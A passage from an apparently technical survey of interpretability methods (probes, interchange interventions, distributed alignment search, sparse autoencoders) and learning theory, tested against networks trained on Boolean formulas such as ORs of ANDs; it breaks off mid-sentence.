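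On our formula, the researcher would fit a probe for x₃ with x₁₁ false and test it with x₁₁ true. This works perfectly on a copying layer. In a layer with one neuron per clause, x₃ has no effect while x₁₁ is false, so the probe has no signal to fit. Reversing the order also fails. With x₁₁ true, the clause neuron equals x₃ and the probe fits perfectly, but with x₁₁ false the probe always outputs "false" and is right only half the time. We should therefore expect a layer that has replaced its variables with clauses to fail this test on x₃.

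To test for a direction for the clause x₃ ∧ x₁₁, the researcher would fit the probe on inputs where x₉ ∧ x₁₃ is false and test it on inputs where x₉ ∧ x₁₃ is true. A clause direction passes, but so does a layer that only copies its inputs, because a cut-off of 1.5 on x₃ + x₁₁ identifies when the clause is true in both contexts. The test is most useful for ruling out activations that lie at random positions, where Bernardi and colleagues found that a decoder can separate every grouping but generalises at chance. The activations of an untrained ReLU layer are less random because they still partly follow the inputs, so the researcher should also run this test on an untrained network.

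### Deleting and adding the clause

The next checks change the activation to test whether the network uses the direction. Deleting the clause means moving the activation along the direction to its value when x₃ ∧ x₁₁ is false, and adding the clause means moving it to its value when x₃ ∧ x₁₁ is true.

The formula gives an exact prediction. Because the clauses are joined by OR, changing one of them should affect the output only on inputs where no other clause is true. The clause x₃ ∧ x₁₁ is true on four combinations, and on one of these x₉ ∧ x₁₃ is also true. Deleting the clause should therefore change the output on three. Adding it should change the output on nine of the twelve combinations where it is false, and leave the other three alone. We can make the same count for other candidates:

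| What the direction represents | Outputs changed by setting it to false | Outputs changed by setting it to true |
|---|---|---|
| x₃ | 3 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| x₃ ∧ x₁₁ | 3 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| the whole formula | 7 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| x₃ ∧ x₉, decodable but unused | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the clause changes the same three outputs as deleting the variable x₃, and adding it changes the same nine as adding the final answer, so neither intervention is enough alone. The researcher needs both, because the clause is the only candidate in the table for which deletion changes three outputs and addition changes nine. The researcher should also check which outputs change, as well as how many.

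The size of the change also matters, because a large enough change along almost any direction that later layers use will flip the output. Taking the new value from the network's activation on another real input avoids choosing an arbitrary size.

### Interchange interventions

In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, the base and the source, then replaces part of the base activation with the corresponding part of the source activation and lets the base run continue. If the hypothesis is that the swapped part holds the first clause, x₃ ∧ x₁₁, the output should be the formula's value with that clause taken from the source and the second clause from the base. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the output matches the prediction.

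This accuracy needs a baseline too. The 16 combinations give 256 pairs of base and source. The swap should change the output only if the first clause has different values in the two inputs and the second clause is false in the base, which is true of 72 pairs. A swap that does nothing therefore scores 184 out of 256, or about 72%. Replacing the whole activation, which always gives the source's output, also scores 184 out of 256. It is more informative to report accuracy separately for pairs where the output should change and pairs where it shouldn't.

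Swapping individual neurons can miss a variable that is spread over several of them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes p ∧ q. Its hidden layer rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees, so that

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and the output is "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. This is correct on all four inputs. Now take the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). If h₁ held p, copying it from the source should make the output true. But h₁ is 0.60 in the source and h₂ is 0.94 in the base, and their sum of 1.54 is below the cut-off. If we first rotate the activation back by 20 degrees, the new axes are exactly p and q, and every swap gives the predicted result. The network did hold p and q separately, but along directions that mix the two neurons.

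### Learning which subspace to swap

In a larger layer, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search to learn it. The method rotates the activation, swaps a chosen number of the new coordinates between base and source, rotates back, and compares the output with the hypothesised algorithm's prediction. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch, while the network's weights stay fixed.

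The main test was a task with known subexpressions. A network received four objects and had to compute (w = x) = (y = z), which is true when both pairs match or neither does. In the first hidden layer of a small network, the method found subspaces for w = x and y = z with 100% accuracy. A search over groups of individual neurons reached at most 60%, where guessing gives about 50%. These scores are somewhat optimistic because they are the best of three attempts and were measured on the same pairs used to fit the rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the safer procedure of measuring accuracy on new pairs.

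A layer can score perfectly on new pairs without having computed the subexpression. Suppose a layer only copies the four variables of our formula, and the next layer computes ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − 1). The next layer depends on x₃ and x₁₁ only through their sum, so swapping the direction x₃ + x₁₁ changes the first clause exactly as predicted. The accuracy is 100%, although the layer being tested hasn't computed the AND.

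Geiger and colleagues test for this problem by learning a second rotation inside a subexpression's subspace and checking whether they can swap one of the subexpression's inputs alone. In the equality task, swaps of the first object's identity inside the subspace for w = x failed, scoring about 51%, so the subspace seemed to hold the relation and not the objects. They also used BERT, a pretrained language model, on pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and found a subspace for whether the first word entails the second, again with 100% accuracy. But swaps of a single word's identity inside that subspace also worked 97% to 98% of the time, so the subspace stored the two words rather than the relation. On our formula, the researcher would check whether swapping some part of the clause's subspace changes x₃ alone.

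The search can also succeed by finding directions that happen to work in a large network. Geiger and colleagues applied it to networks with random, frozen weights that performed at chance on the equality task. The accuracy of the swaps stayed at chance in small networks, but rose above it when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. An untrained network is therefore as important a control for learned swaps as for probes.

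### How learned swaps can mislead

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a more specific way to get a false positive. A swap needs a direction whose value differs between base and source and that can affect the output. The method can construct such a direction by adding two unrelated ones that each supply one of these properties.

Suppose a layer has two extra neurons that contribute nothing to the network's answers. The first outputs 1 when x₃ ∧ x₁₁ is true and 0 otherwise, but has an output weight of zero. The second has an output weight of 2 but is 0 on every input. A swap along the diagonal between them replaces the diagonal component of a base activation, (0, 0), with that of a source activation, (1, 0). The source's component is 1/√2, so the patched activation is (0.5, 0.5). The second neuron now fires and raises the output by 1. The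 diagonal therefore appears to carry the clause to the output, although the network never uses it for this.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a language model whose task was to predict which of two people in a sentence received something. The direction seemed to encode the order of the names, but it was in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They expect similar directions to be common in the layers between two parts of a model that exchange a feature. They don't reject the method, though, and they also report a direction elsewhere in the model that encodes the same information and passed further tests.

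The two neurons above can equally be described as two diagonals, one that raises the output by 1 when swapped and one that lowers it by 1. On this reading, the network does carry the clause to the output, but in two parts that cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions are equivalent, but find it implausible that so many layers would contain perfectly cancelling pairs. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports that Wu and colleagues dispute that the pathway is dormant.

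Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest comparing the learned swap with a swap of the whole activation at the same place, which doesn't require settling this dispute. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output the other way. The comparison exposes the problem in the example, where the diagonal has an effect of 1 and the whole has an effect of 0. For our formula, the base and source should agree on x₉ and x₁₃, so that swapping the whole activation changes only the first clause.

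Such excesses are common in language models. For a film-review task, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained distributed alignment search with its usual objective, cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. In six small models, swapping the learned direction just before the output moved the answer 2.0 to 4.8 times as far as replacing the entire input. When they changed only the objective, to match the effect of replacing the entire input, most of the excess disappeared. A large effect from swapping a learned direction is therefore partly a result of the training objective.

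Sutter and colleagues (2025) raise a broader objection. If the map that selects what to swap can be any invertible function, and not just a rotation, a researcher can align almost any algorithm with almost any network. In our formula, for example, fixing the irrelevant variables leaves 16 activations, and we can give each one a four-digit code: x₃ ⊕ x₉, x₉, x₁₁ and x₁₃. No two inputs share a code, so if their activations are all different, some non-linear map converts activations into codes and back. Suppose the algorithm first computes x₃ ⊕ x₉ and later recovers x₃ from it. Swapping the first digit of a code produces the code of another ordinary input. The map turns that code into the input's activation, so the network gives the correct answer for that input, as the algorithm predicts. The accuracy is therefore 100%, even though the network may never have computed the XOR.

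The usual reply is to allow only rotations, or other linear maps. In the example, this rules out the map unless the XOR already has a direction of its own. But the restriction assumes that features are linear, which is part of what the researcher is testing. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) defend the assumption for transformers by arguing that any feature which a later component reads linearly must lie in a fixed subspace. But when they replaced the linear output of a small transformer with a non-linear one and trained it on division modulo 97, the transformer was right about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on its activations was right only about 20%. Linear maps can also be too flexible. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that, in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, a linear map sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the map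 had learned part of the task. So the restriction makes a positive result more meaningful, but the random-network control is still needed. A negative result could mean either that the feature is absent or that it is non-linear.

### Probes that decode but don't steer

A researcher can also take a direction from a probe, instead of learning it from swaps, and then intervene along it. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that the result can depend on whether the probe penalises large weights, a setting that many studies treat as a detail. Ordinary least squares minimises only the prediction error, while ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights.

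Emneby and colleagues compared the two on two networks. The first was a four-layer transformer trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. Predicting the next symbol requires the probability of each state given the symbols so far, and they could calculate the correct output for any change in these probabilities. The second was Meta's language model Llama-2-7B, which they asked to complete the birth years of 8,000 people born in the 20th century. They swapped the activation's component along the probe's direction between two people and checked whether the predicted decade moved towards the other person's.

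They call a direction intervention-faithful if changing the feature along it changes the output as it should. They measure this with the intervention loss, which is the mean squared difference between the output after the intervention and the correct output. The table includes distributed alignment search (DAS) as a reference because it finds directions through interventions rather than decoding.

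| Network | Method | Decoding error | Intervention loss | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

In both networks, the least-squares probe decoded most accurately but was the worst at steering. On Llama, intervening with it gave the same loss as not intervening. Testing the probe on new data would have exposed the problem in Llama, where the decoding error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, but not in the small transformer. There, it still decoded new sequences about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, and still had almost no effect on the output.

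The explanation is a short calculation. Divide the activations into uncorrelated directions by principal component analysis. The weight that a probe gives to each direction is then

w = c / (v + λ/n),

where c is the covariance of that direction with the feature, v is the variance of the activations along it and n is the number of examples. Without a penalty, λ is zero, so a tiny covariance produces a large weight if the variance is tinier still. In the small transformer, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ received more than 90% of the probe's squared weight. With a penalty, the denominator can't fall below λ/n, and such directions receive almost no weight.

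The same thing could easily happen with a clause. Suppose one neuron drives the output and carries x₃ ∧ x₁₁ with some noise, while an unused neuron outputs 0.001 when the clause is true and 0 otherwise. Least squares gives the first neuron a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 1,000, which decodes the clause perfectly. Swapping along that direction changes the activation by 0.001 and doesn't affect the output. A ridge penalty strongly discourages a weight of 1,000, so the probe relies on the first neuron instead. The danger is greatest when a researcher fits the probe to the full truth table of a small formula, because no inputs are left to test it on.

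Emneby and colleagues recommend fitting ridge probes with a range of penalties and keeping the one with the lowest intervention loss. As the penalty grows, the loss falls and then rises again, so the largest penalty isn't the best. The ridge probe also doesn't simply pick the direction in which the activations vary most. In Llama, it gave little weight to that direction, even though the activations varied about 6,700 times more along it than along the chosen one.

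This is good evidence against unpenalised regression, but weaker evidence that ridge regression finds the directions a network uses. The calculation supports only the first claim, and the evidence for the second comes from two networks. Even the best direction in Llama only halved the intervention loss. The theory also covers only regression on continuous quantities. Most probes for true-or-false features are logistic classifiers, which Emneby and colleagues leave for future work.

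### Directions found without labels

Every method so far starts with a feature that the researcher has named. A sparse autoencoder starts with the activations alone. It is a small second network that learns to reconstruct each activation h as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

f = ReLU(Eh + e), ĥ = Df + r.

The matrix E and the offsets e turn the activation into a list f of non-negative numbers, called latents. Each latent multiplies the corresponding column of D, which is a direction, and r is another offset. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty, often proportional to the sum of the latents, so that only a few latents are active on any input. The columns of D usually have length 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the latents small and the columns long. Researchers hope that each column is the direction of one feature.

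With a Boolean formula, we can check this against the known list of features, and a small example shows how it can fail. Suppose a layer only copies two variables, a and b, along perpendicular axes. The obvious autoencoder has one latent for each variable. It reconstructs every activation exactly, and its latents add up to 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs, for an average penalty of 1. But an autoencoder with three latents can do better:

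- ReLU(a − b), with the direction (1, 0), active only when a is true and b is false
- ReLU(b − a), with the direction (0, 1), active only when b is true and a is false
- √2 × ReLU(a + b − 1), with the direction (1, 1)/√2, active only when both are true

This also reconstructs every activation exactly. When both variables are true, its penalty is √2 instead of 2, which brings the average down to 0.85. So the training objective favours a latent for a ∧ b even in a layer where the network has computed no AND. The autoencoder then has no latent for a or for b. It can compute the conjunction itself because it has a ReLU, like the neurons in the previous section.

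The benefit is smaller for sparse inputs. If each variable is true 10% of the time, both are true on only 1% of inputs, and the combined latent reduces the average penalty by about 3% instead of 15%. If the number of latents is limited, the third one may then be more useful for representing something else. The combined latent becomes more useful again when the variables are often true together.

Such errors are harder to see in language models, because nobody has a list of the true features. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that an autoencoder can score well on standard evaluations while splitting one feature into several latents, as happens to a and b here. They also cite experiments in which autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their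 random starting values. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the directions an autoencoder finds.

Interventions don't necessarily expose a combined latent either. If the next layer computes ReLU(a + b − 1), removing the latent for a ∧ b turns the conjunction off and adding it turns the conjunction on, as would happen with a true clause direction. A regression of this layer's activations on a and b reveals the error, because a and b explain all of the variance.

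## When training should produce intermediate subexpressions

Theory can sometimes predict which subexpressions the tests in the previous section should find in a trained network. A network trained on (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d) receives only the variables and the final answer, so nothing in its data identifies a ∧ b as a subexpression. The usual training method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error on that answer. The simplest way for it to arrive at a ∧ b is for even a rough version of it to reduce the error.

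### Learning a circuit one layer at a time

*Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) studies formulas that form a tree. The leaves are the variables, each gate applies some Boolean function to two values from the level below, and the last gate outputs the formula's value. Our example is such a tree, with two AND gates on the first level and an OR gate on the second.

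Their network has the same shape as the tree. A small block of ReLU neurons replaces each gate, takes the same two inputs, and outputs a number between −1 and 1. Four hidden neurons are enough for a block to compute any two-input gate. Training starts with the level nearest the variables. The algorithm averages the outputs of all blocks on that level, uses the average to predict the final answer, and adjusts the blocks to improve the prediction. It then freezes those blocks and trains the next level on their outputs.

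Every block therefore learns from the final answer alone. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that it still learns the right gate if the gate's value correlates strongly enough with the answer. Write true as 1 and false as −1, and let c be the average product of the gate's value and the answer. This is the share of inputs on which the two agree minus the share on which they differ. The correlation condition is that

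|c| > |m| + Δ

for every variable and gate that affects the answer, where m is the average answer and Δ is a positive margin. In other words, for one of the gate's two values, the rarer answer has to become the more likely one. If the variables are also independent, and none is almost always true or almost always false, the trained network very probably makes no errors at all. For a given margin, the number of examples and training steps it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of variables.

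### Two small examples

When the 16 inputs are equally likely, a ∧ b is true on 4 of them, and (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d) is true on those same 4. On the other 12, a ∧ b is false, and the formula is false on 9. The two agree on 13 inputs and differ on 3, so their correlation is 10/16, or 0.625. The formula's average answer is (7 − 9)/16, or −0.125, so a ∧ b meets the condition. Each variable also meets it, with a correlation of 0.375.

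To see what the gradient does, take the block that reads a and b, and average the answer over all values of c and d:

| a, b | Average answer for (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d) | Average answer for a ⊕ b ⊕ c ⊕ d |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 01 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 |

For the first formula, raising the block's output on 11 and lowering it on the other three patterns reduces the error, so gradient descent changes the output in those directions. The change is the same for 00, 01 and 10, because when a ∧ b is false, the answer doesn't depend on the separate values of a and b. The block ends up with one value on 11 and another on the rest, which makes it an AND gate.

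In the second formula, a ⊕ b has zero correlation with the output, because it agrees with a ⊕ b ⊕ c ⊕ d exactly when c ⊕ d is false, which happens on 8 of the 16 inputs. All four averages are also zero, so training doesn't push the block to treat 01 differently from 11. In Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's algorithm, the block's output ends up at the same constant on all four patterns, so the next level receives no information about a and b. A different architecture wouldn't remove the problem in general. XORs of many variables, known as parities, belong to this class of circuits, and earlier results imply that no gradient-based method with even slight noise can learn all of them efficiently.

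The difficulty depends on the inputs as well as the formula. If each variable is true 60% of the time, c and d have the same value on 52% of inputs, so the correlation between a ⊕ b and the four-way XOR is 0.04, compared with 0 on uniform inputs. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons to compute the XOR of 5 out of 128 variables. It reached perfect accuracy on inputs with such a bias but failed completely on uniform inputs. If each variable is true only 10% of the time, the correlation between a ⊕ b and the four-way XOR is 0.64. Success on sparse inputs is therefore no evidence that a network can learn XORs on uniform inputs.

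Even ORs of ANDs can fail the condition when one answer is much more common than the other. For the OR of eight separate two-variable ANDs from the first section, the average answer on uniform inputs is 0.80, and each clause's correlation with the answer has a magnitude of only 0.30. If we reweight the inputs so that true and false answers are equally common, much as Adler and colleagues did, the average answer becomes 0 and each clause has a correlation of 0.28, which is then enough to meet the condition.

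For any tree of ANDs, ORs and their negations, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz construct a distribution on which their algorithm recovers every gate. To generate each example, they choose the final answer by a coin toss and work backwards, picking for each gate a random pair of inputs that gives the required value. In our example, a ∧ b then has a correlation of 2/3 with the answer, while a alone has a correlation of 4/9. They acknowledge that these distributions are artificial.

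### How much the wiring contributes

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, point out that this result requires an architecture that matches the circuit. A block that reads only a and b can learn only a function of a and b. Suppose the block read a and c instead. If both are false, the formula is false. If only a is true, the formula reduces to b, if only c is true it reduces to d, and if both are true it reduces to b ∨ d. The next level would have to distinguish all four cases, but a single true-or-false output can distinguish only two.

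In an ordinary fully connected layer, each neuron receives all the variables as input, so it could learn any of many competing features. The table shows how some of these features correlate with (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d) on uniform inputs.

| Feature | Agrees with the formula on | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| a | 11 of 16 inputs | 0.375 |
| a ∧ c | 11 | 0.375 |
| a ∨ c | 11 | 0.375 |
| a ∧ b | 13 | 0.625 |
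| at least three variables true | 14 | 0.75 |

The feature with the highest correlation isn't part of the formula, and a single neuron can compute it as easily as a ∧ b. The equivalent AND of ORs from the first section contains a ∨ c, but neither version contains a ∧ c, which correlates just as well. So the theorem explains why a network with the right wiring learns the clauses, but not why a fully connected network would, even though Adler and colleagues found that theirs did.

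Some formulas force a network to compute intermediate values of some kind. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz show that a network with one hidden layer and bounded weights would need exponentially many neurons for some trees of ANDs and ORs. A deep network of moderate size can learn these formulas with their algorithm, given a suitable distribution.

### Staircase functions

Abbe and several co-authors developed a theory that doesn't depend on wiring the network like the formula. It uses the expansion from the section on baselines, which writes any Boolean function as a sum of products of variables with the values 1 and −1. Their main example is the staircase function

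S_k = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + … + z₁z₂⋯z_k,

in which each term adds one variable to the previous one. More generally, a function has the staircase property if every term with two or more variables contains all but one of the variables of that term in another, smaller term of the sum.

Abbe and colleagues (2021) trained a network with five ReLU layers of 40 neurons on inputs with 30 variables. It learned S₁₀ almost perfectly. With the same settings, the network made no progress on the last term alone, z₁z₂⋯z₁₀, although that function is simpler to write down. When they tracked the coefficients of the network's output during training on S₁₀, the terms appeared in order, from the single variable up to the product of all ten. Each term apparently made the next one easier to learn.

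Their proof follows this process neuron by neuron. The network in the proof has sparse, random connections, each neuron squares the weighted sum of its inputs, and training handles one neuron at a time. For the target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, it proceeds as follows:

1. A neuron that reads z₂ and a constant stays blank, because z₂ alone doesn't correlate with the target. A neuron that reads z₁ and a constant learns z₁.
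2. The remaining error is z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃. A neuron that reads both the first neuron and z₂ can now reduce it by learning their product, which it gets from a square, since (z₁ + z₂)²/2 − 1 = z₁z₂.
3. A neuron that reads the second neuron and z₃ learns z₁z₂z₃ in the same way.

This is probably the clearest theoretical case of training that builds intermediate parts, since nobody tells the network which variables to combine. The parts are products, which in true-or-false terms are XORs or their negations. But the training procedure is unusual because it trains neurons separately, adds noise to the weights and deletes small weights. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that ordinary ReLU networks also learn staircase functions efficiently, and their experiment supports this. However, they tracked only coefficients of the network's output, which don't establish that any hidden layer had a direction for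 z₁z₂.

Later work replaced the special network with a standard one that has a single hidden layer. In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) say a function has this property if we can order its terms so that each one adds at most one variable not in any earlier term. The function z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has the property, but z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ does not, because z₃z₄ adds two new variables. For very wide networks, they prove that the property is necessary for learning from a number of examples proportional to d, the total number of input variables. It is also nearly sufficient, with exceptions that include some symmetric functions.

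Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extend this to functions whose terms can add several new variables at once. They define the leap L as the largest number of new variables any term adds, with the terms ordered to make that number as small as possible. They conjecture that, with d input variables, the number of training steps grows roughly as d to the power L − 1, or as d if L is 1. They prove a version only for normally distributed inputs, one hidden layer and a modified training procedure. In an experiment with 100 binary variables, the target had four terms, with 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables, each containing all the variables of the one before. The error fell in steps as the network learned each new group of variables.

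On uniform inputs, the expansion of (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d) has a separate term for each variable, with coefficient 3/16. The longer terms add no new variables, so the leap is 1. The leap is also 1 for any formula of ANDs and ORs in which no variable appears both with and without a negation, although the single-variable terms are small when the clauses are long. The expansion of a ⊕ b ⊕ c ⊕ d has only one term besides any constant, and that term contains all four variables, so the leap is 4. With 100 input variables, the conjecture gives on the order of a million steps for this formula, ignoring constant factors. If the network had to output the sum of z_a z_b and z_a z_b z_c z_d instead, the leap would be 2 and the estimate would drop to about a hundred steps.

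An intermediate XOR makes the full XOR much easier to learn, but only if it contributes to the target on its own. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, a 2026 theoretical study, uses targets with this property. Its "deep quadratic" functions sum all the products in a binary tree, so each level of the tree adds terms to the target that one layer can learn before the next layer combines them.

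The leap theory predicts that ANDs and ORs are easy to learn, but not which intermediate subexpressions the network will compute. The leap depends only on the truth table, so it is the same for (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d) and for the equivalent AND of ORs. We therefore can't use it to predict whether the network will have a direction for a ∧ b or for a ∨ c.

### Parities and hidden progress

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied the hard case, in which networks had to learn the XOR of k variables out of n on uniform inputs. This XOR is uncorrelated with the XOR of any other set of variables, including every smaller subset of the k, so a neuron that computed a ⊕ b would not bring the output closer to a ⊕ b ⊕ c ⊕ d.

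Even so, for n up to 30 and k up to 4, fifteen network designs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of runs, for at least one choice of learning rate. In most designs, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell quickly. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's failed run, because that run involved a much larger search. The leap conjecture suggests that Barak and colleagues' largest problem takes about 30³ = 27,000 steps, while the XOR of 5 variables out of 128 takes about 128⁴, or roughly 270 million.

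Barak and colleagues conclude that training makes steady progress during the plateau, although neither the error nor the loss reveals it. If the network were searching at random until it happened on a solution, some runs should succeed very early, but none did in a million trials. The time to success also depended mainly on the initial weights, not on which examples the network received.

This progress comes from a small difference in the gradient. A ReLU neuron with random weights responds weakly to products of several variables, as the earlier calculation of interactions showed for pairs. Abbe and colleagues estimate that, at the start of training, the signal is of order d^(−(k−1)/2) for a weight on a relevant variable and d^(−(k+1)/2) for a weight on an irrelevant one. For the XOR of 4 variables out of 100, these are 0.001 and 0.00001. Both are too small to affect accuracy at first, but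 the signal on the relevant variables is a hundred times stronger, so their weights gradually stand out.

Researchers who probe a network during training should therefore save its weights throughout the plateau, because the hidden layer may still be changing while accuracy is flat. But the hidden layer can make progress without learning subexpressions. If a neuron's weights on a, b, c and d all grow relative to the others, its interactions among those variables become easier to decode. A probe for a ⊕ b may then improve, but so may a probe for a ⊕ c. Because XOR is symmetric, a ⊕ b is no more a part of a ⊕ b ⊕ c ⊕ d than a ⊕ c is. The improvement would show that the network has found the relevant variables, but not that it combines them in a particular order. Even to show that much, researchers would have to compare the probes' scores with those for XORs of irrelevant variables and with those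 at the start of training.

Barak and colleagues also report an example in which training one layer at a time can't work but training all layers together does. The correlation condition is therefore a guide to layer-by-layer training, and training all layers together can sometimes succeed when the condition doesn't hold.

### Conjunctions built in by design

A network can also contain conjunctions by design. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, introduced MACCHIATO, a method that infers a Boolean circuit from examples and then converts it into a ReLU network. It starts by predicting "false" everywhere. It then looks for the few variables that most often change the remaining error when they flip, and builds a small truth table of the error on those variables. ESPRESSO, a standard program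 for simplifying logic, turns this table into an OR of ANDs. MACCHIATO combines the result with its previous prediction by XOR, which corrects the errors it has identified, and repeats.

The conversion replaces each gate by a fixed group of neurons. If s is the number of true inputs to a gate with r inputs, then

AND = ReLU(s − r + 1) − ReLU(s − r) and OR = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1).

The second term of the AND is always zero for true-or-false inputs, so with two inputs it reduces to the hand-built neuron ReLU(a + b − 1). If the method found (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d) in a single round, the network would have layers of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 neurons, and a ∧ b would have its own direction in the second layer. A probe would find this direction and an intervention would confirm it, but neither result would be evidence about what gradient descent learns. *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* offers a similar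 guarantee for a model in which every parameter setting corresponds to a circuit and each unit's value equals the value of one gate.

Building in the logic doesn't always give a more accurate network. Ghoukasian and Kratsios compared their converted circuits with ReLU networks of the same depth and hidden width, trained in the usual way. On functions of 8 relevant variables out of 15, with 1,000 examples, the converted circuits were right on 99.3% of inputs and the trained networks on 72.7%. When both had the full truth table for 20 variables, the trained networks were right on every input and the converted circuits on 91.8%, because each correction could use at most six of the eight relevant variables.

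The guarantee covers the function the network computes, but the network's circuit may not resemble the formula behind the examples. The guarantee also ends once the network is fine-tuned, since this can change the gates. That makes such networks useful for checking the methods in the previous section. A researcher could convert a known formula into a network, confirm that a probe and an interchange intervention both find a ∧ b, and then continue with ordinary training to see whether the direction remains.

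### Deep networks trained on one fixed formula

The obvious experiment is to train an ordinary deep network on one nested formula and probe each layer for the formula's subexpressions. There seem to be no published experiments of this kind from 2025 or 2026, although some may be described in other terms. The closest work, by Adler and colleagues, used networks with one hidden layer and formulas with no nesting beyond an OR of ANDs.

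Networks with more layers can fit fixed formulas. Tavares, Avelar and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Boolean Function Learnability on Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks with hidden layers of 200 and 100 neurons on ANDs of ORs that encode problems such as colouring a graph. Average accuracy was close to 100%, and the networks were perfect on a set of much larger formulas, some with hundreds of thousands of variables. But the networks only had to separate solutions from random assignments of truth values, and simple decision trees also did well on the larger formulas. A network could perhaps tell solutions and random assignments apart by general differences, without evaluating every OR.

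*On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) fits linear probes to every layer of networks made of logic gates, but the networks classify photographs, and the probes predict what a picture shows, not the value of a subexpression. Probe accuracy fell with depth in randomly wired networks and rose when every layer also received the original input. *Statistical Guarantees for Reasoning Probes on Looped Boolean Circuits* (2026) concerns the nodes of a Boolean circuit, but it is a theoretical analysis that uses the circuit as a model of a reasoning system. More studies have examined transformers that read nested formulas as text.

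The theory suggests a good formula for the missing experiment, (a ⊕ b) ∧ (c ⊕ d). On uniform inputs its expansion is

(1 − z_a z_b − z_c z_d + z_a z_b z_c z_d)/4,

so no single variable correlates with the answer, and a ⊕ b and c ⊕ d are the only pairwise XORs that do. Its leap is 2, which should make it learnable in reasonable time. If the network builds the formula's parts, a probe should decode a ⊕ b better than a ⊕ c, although the variables alone explain none of the variance of either. The answer itself carries some information about a ⊕ b, but the researcher can remove that advantage by testing only on inputs where c ⊕ d is false, since the answer is then always "false".

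## Networks trained on OR-of-AND formulas

The theory in the previous section does not settle whether a fully connected network will learn the clauses of its formula. Adler and colleagues investigated this in trained networks by reading the weights directly, without probes. This is possible in a network with one hidden layer because each column of the first weight matrix corresponds to a known variable. Column 3, for example, lists the weights from x₃ to each hidden neuron. If the network combines x₃ with x₁₁, columns 3 and 11 should be related in some way.

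### The feature channel code

Adler and Shavit first proposed the relation they were looking for in a theoretical paper of 2024, as a recipe for setting weights by hand. A feature channel code is the set of hidden neurons to which all variables of one clause connect with matching weights. Take the clause x₃ ∧ x₆ and give both variables a weight of 1 on neurons 4 and 10 and a weight of 0 on all others. With a bias of −1, both neurons compute

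ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1),

like the AND neurons of the hand-built network in the first section, as long as no other variable affects them.

A code of several neurons is useful when clauses share neurons. Otherwise, one neuron per clause would be enough. Suppose x₂ ∧ x₄ also uses neuron 4. Then x₂ and x₃ together make neuron 4 fire, even when neither clause is true. But neuron 10 stays at zero, so the total over the code of x₃ ∧ x₆ is only half of what it would be if that clause were true. The more neurons a code has, the less a single shared neuron affects the total. Sharing lets a layer compute more ANDs than it has neurons. Adler and Shavit put the limit at the order of n²/log n pairwise ANDs for n neurons.

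### Eight clauses in sixteen neurons

A recipe for setting weights by hand is no evidence that gradient descent will find it. To check this, Adler and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output on

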